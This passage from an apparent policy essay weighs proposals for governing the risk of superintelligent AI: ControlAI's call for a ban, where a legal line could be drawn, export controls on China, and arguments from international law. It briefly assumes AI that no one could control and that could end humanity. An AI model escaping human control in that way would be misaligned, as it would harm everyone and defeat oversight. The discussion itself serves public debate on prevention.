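Some campaigners think no developer should be allowed to ask for approval. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for governments to prohibit anyone, anywhere, from developing superintelligence, on the grounds that it could arrive before 2030 and no method exists to control it. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

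For an action that could end humanity, a ban has strong advantages. The regulator would not have to estimate probabilities or bargain with each company over the limit. A ban would also treat every company alike, so a careful developer could no longer complain that a less careful one would take its place.

The difficulty is defining the action to prohibit. ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI that is "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". That is a fair description of what people fear, but an inspector could confirm that a system met it only after someone had built the system, when the ban would already have failed. A workable law would have to prohibit some earlier step that inspectors can recognize, such as training above a stated amount of computing power or letting models run AI research without people. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria also disagreed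 about the earlier steps, even though they knew exactly what the last step was, which AI regulators would not.

Any legal line would forbid some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. That is tolerable if the forbidden category is narrow. A ban on models that design their successors without human involvement would barely affect current users of AI. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let models do this, so even he and ControlAI could agree on such a ban. A ban broad enough to stop every route to superintelligence would be far more disruptive and would probably need exceptions, such as for safety research. Once officials started granting exceptions, the ban would become a system of prior approval with a very high standard.

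### Developers in other countries

A company that dislikes one country's rules might train its models somewhere else. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by applying to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and few companies would give up a market that size. The United States could do the same. But restricting market access would not stop a foreign government that wants the technology for itself, or a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and never sells it.

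To deal with China, Amodei would combine regulation at home with measures to slow Chinese developers. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centers remotely, and protect model weights and algorithms from theft. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland accepts the general idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

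The dispute is mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A national law backed by export controls could provide enough time if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, the law can only be a first step toward a treaty. The US and Chinese governments have begun talking, and the White House recently set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that the precautionary principle and human rights law together oblige every state to regulate the existential risk from AI, even without a new treaty. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI but generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be irreversible, so the precautionary principle calls for preventive measures despite the uncertainty. The professors contend that this principle is now part of general international law, which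 binds states whether or not they have signed a particular agreement. Human rights law requires states to protect their people's lives, including from threats that private companies create.

Each step is open to dispute. The professors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the content of the precautionary principle, and governments that dislike it deny that it binds them. The argument also establishes a weaker duty than the avoidance rule. A duty to take preventive measures does not specify which measures, so a government could cite the accord or a disclosure law as evidence that it had complied. Existing treaties do not help much either. According to Druzin and colleagues, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address existential risk.

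Courts have occasionally enforced such duties. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level. But the judges took that figure from a broad scientific and diplomatic consensus about what rich countries had to do. A judge who wanted to order a government to limit the risk of extinction from AI would have no agreed figure to use.
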